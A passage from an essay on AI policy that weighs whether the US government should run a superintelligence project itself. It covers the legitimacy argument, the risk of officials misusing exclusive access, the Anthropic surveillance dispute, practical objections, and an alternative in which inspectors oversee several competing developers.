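If a company can't be trusted with superintelligence and the government can't inspect it properly, the government could build superintelligence itself. The US-China commission has proposed something similar, a new Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness* that some kind of government project will begin by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence. He doesn't expect outright nationalisation, and thinks the companies might instead work for the government much as aircraft manufacturers do.

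The strongest argument for a state project is legitimacy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a department's money, but the public has no such power over Amodei or Altman. Hegseth made this argument when he said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. A state project could also protect the models with the country's best security, and officials would see the models' abilities as they developed instead of waiting for a briefing. Davidson and colleagues accept that it would also end the race between American companies.

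It would also transfer exclusive access from executives to officials. A president who controlled the only superintelligence would have a better claim to it than a company head, but would also command the army and the police. A company that misused its AI would risk prosecution, while officials running a secret project might be able to decide what prosecutors, judges and legislators were allowed to know about it.

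In its dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted the company to lift its ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The company refused, and the public heard about it. A state project would have no supplier to refuse and no contract to argue over. Employees could object, but Joseph Rotblat's resignation from the Manhattan Project shows how little that may achieve when the work is secret. Judge Lin also found that officials had used national security powers to punish a critic, and a state project would give officials like them much greater powers.

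Supporters of a state project can answer that the company's refusal was luck. It depended on one chief executive's views, and another company took the Pentagon's business the same day. That is a good reason not to rely on companies to protect civil liberties. But it supports better laws at least as much as nationalisation, since Congress could ban a use of AI no matter who built the model.

A state project also faces practical objections. A government would find it hard to match the leading companies' spending for long. China would be much more likely to see a bid for dominance in a state project than in companies competing for customers, which would increase the risk of an attack if Katzke and Futerman are right. The Pentagon has often been slow to adopt even finished software, so it may not be a good place to build something harder.

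Some of the benefits of a single project might be possible without one. A law could give government inspectors access to several competing developers, and courts and a well-staffed committee of Congress could oversee how the inspectors used that access. More than one organisation would still be able to build frontier models and to say no to the government. This arrangement would do less than a single project to prevent theft, and it would not end the commercial race.

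A state project might also be hard to undo. The US government took over the railways in December 1917 to help fight the First World War and returned them to their owners in 1920. But controlling the only superintelligence would give officials a means of holding on to power that running the railways did not, so Congress would need to decide before the project began how it would end.
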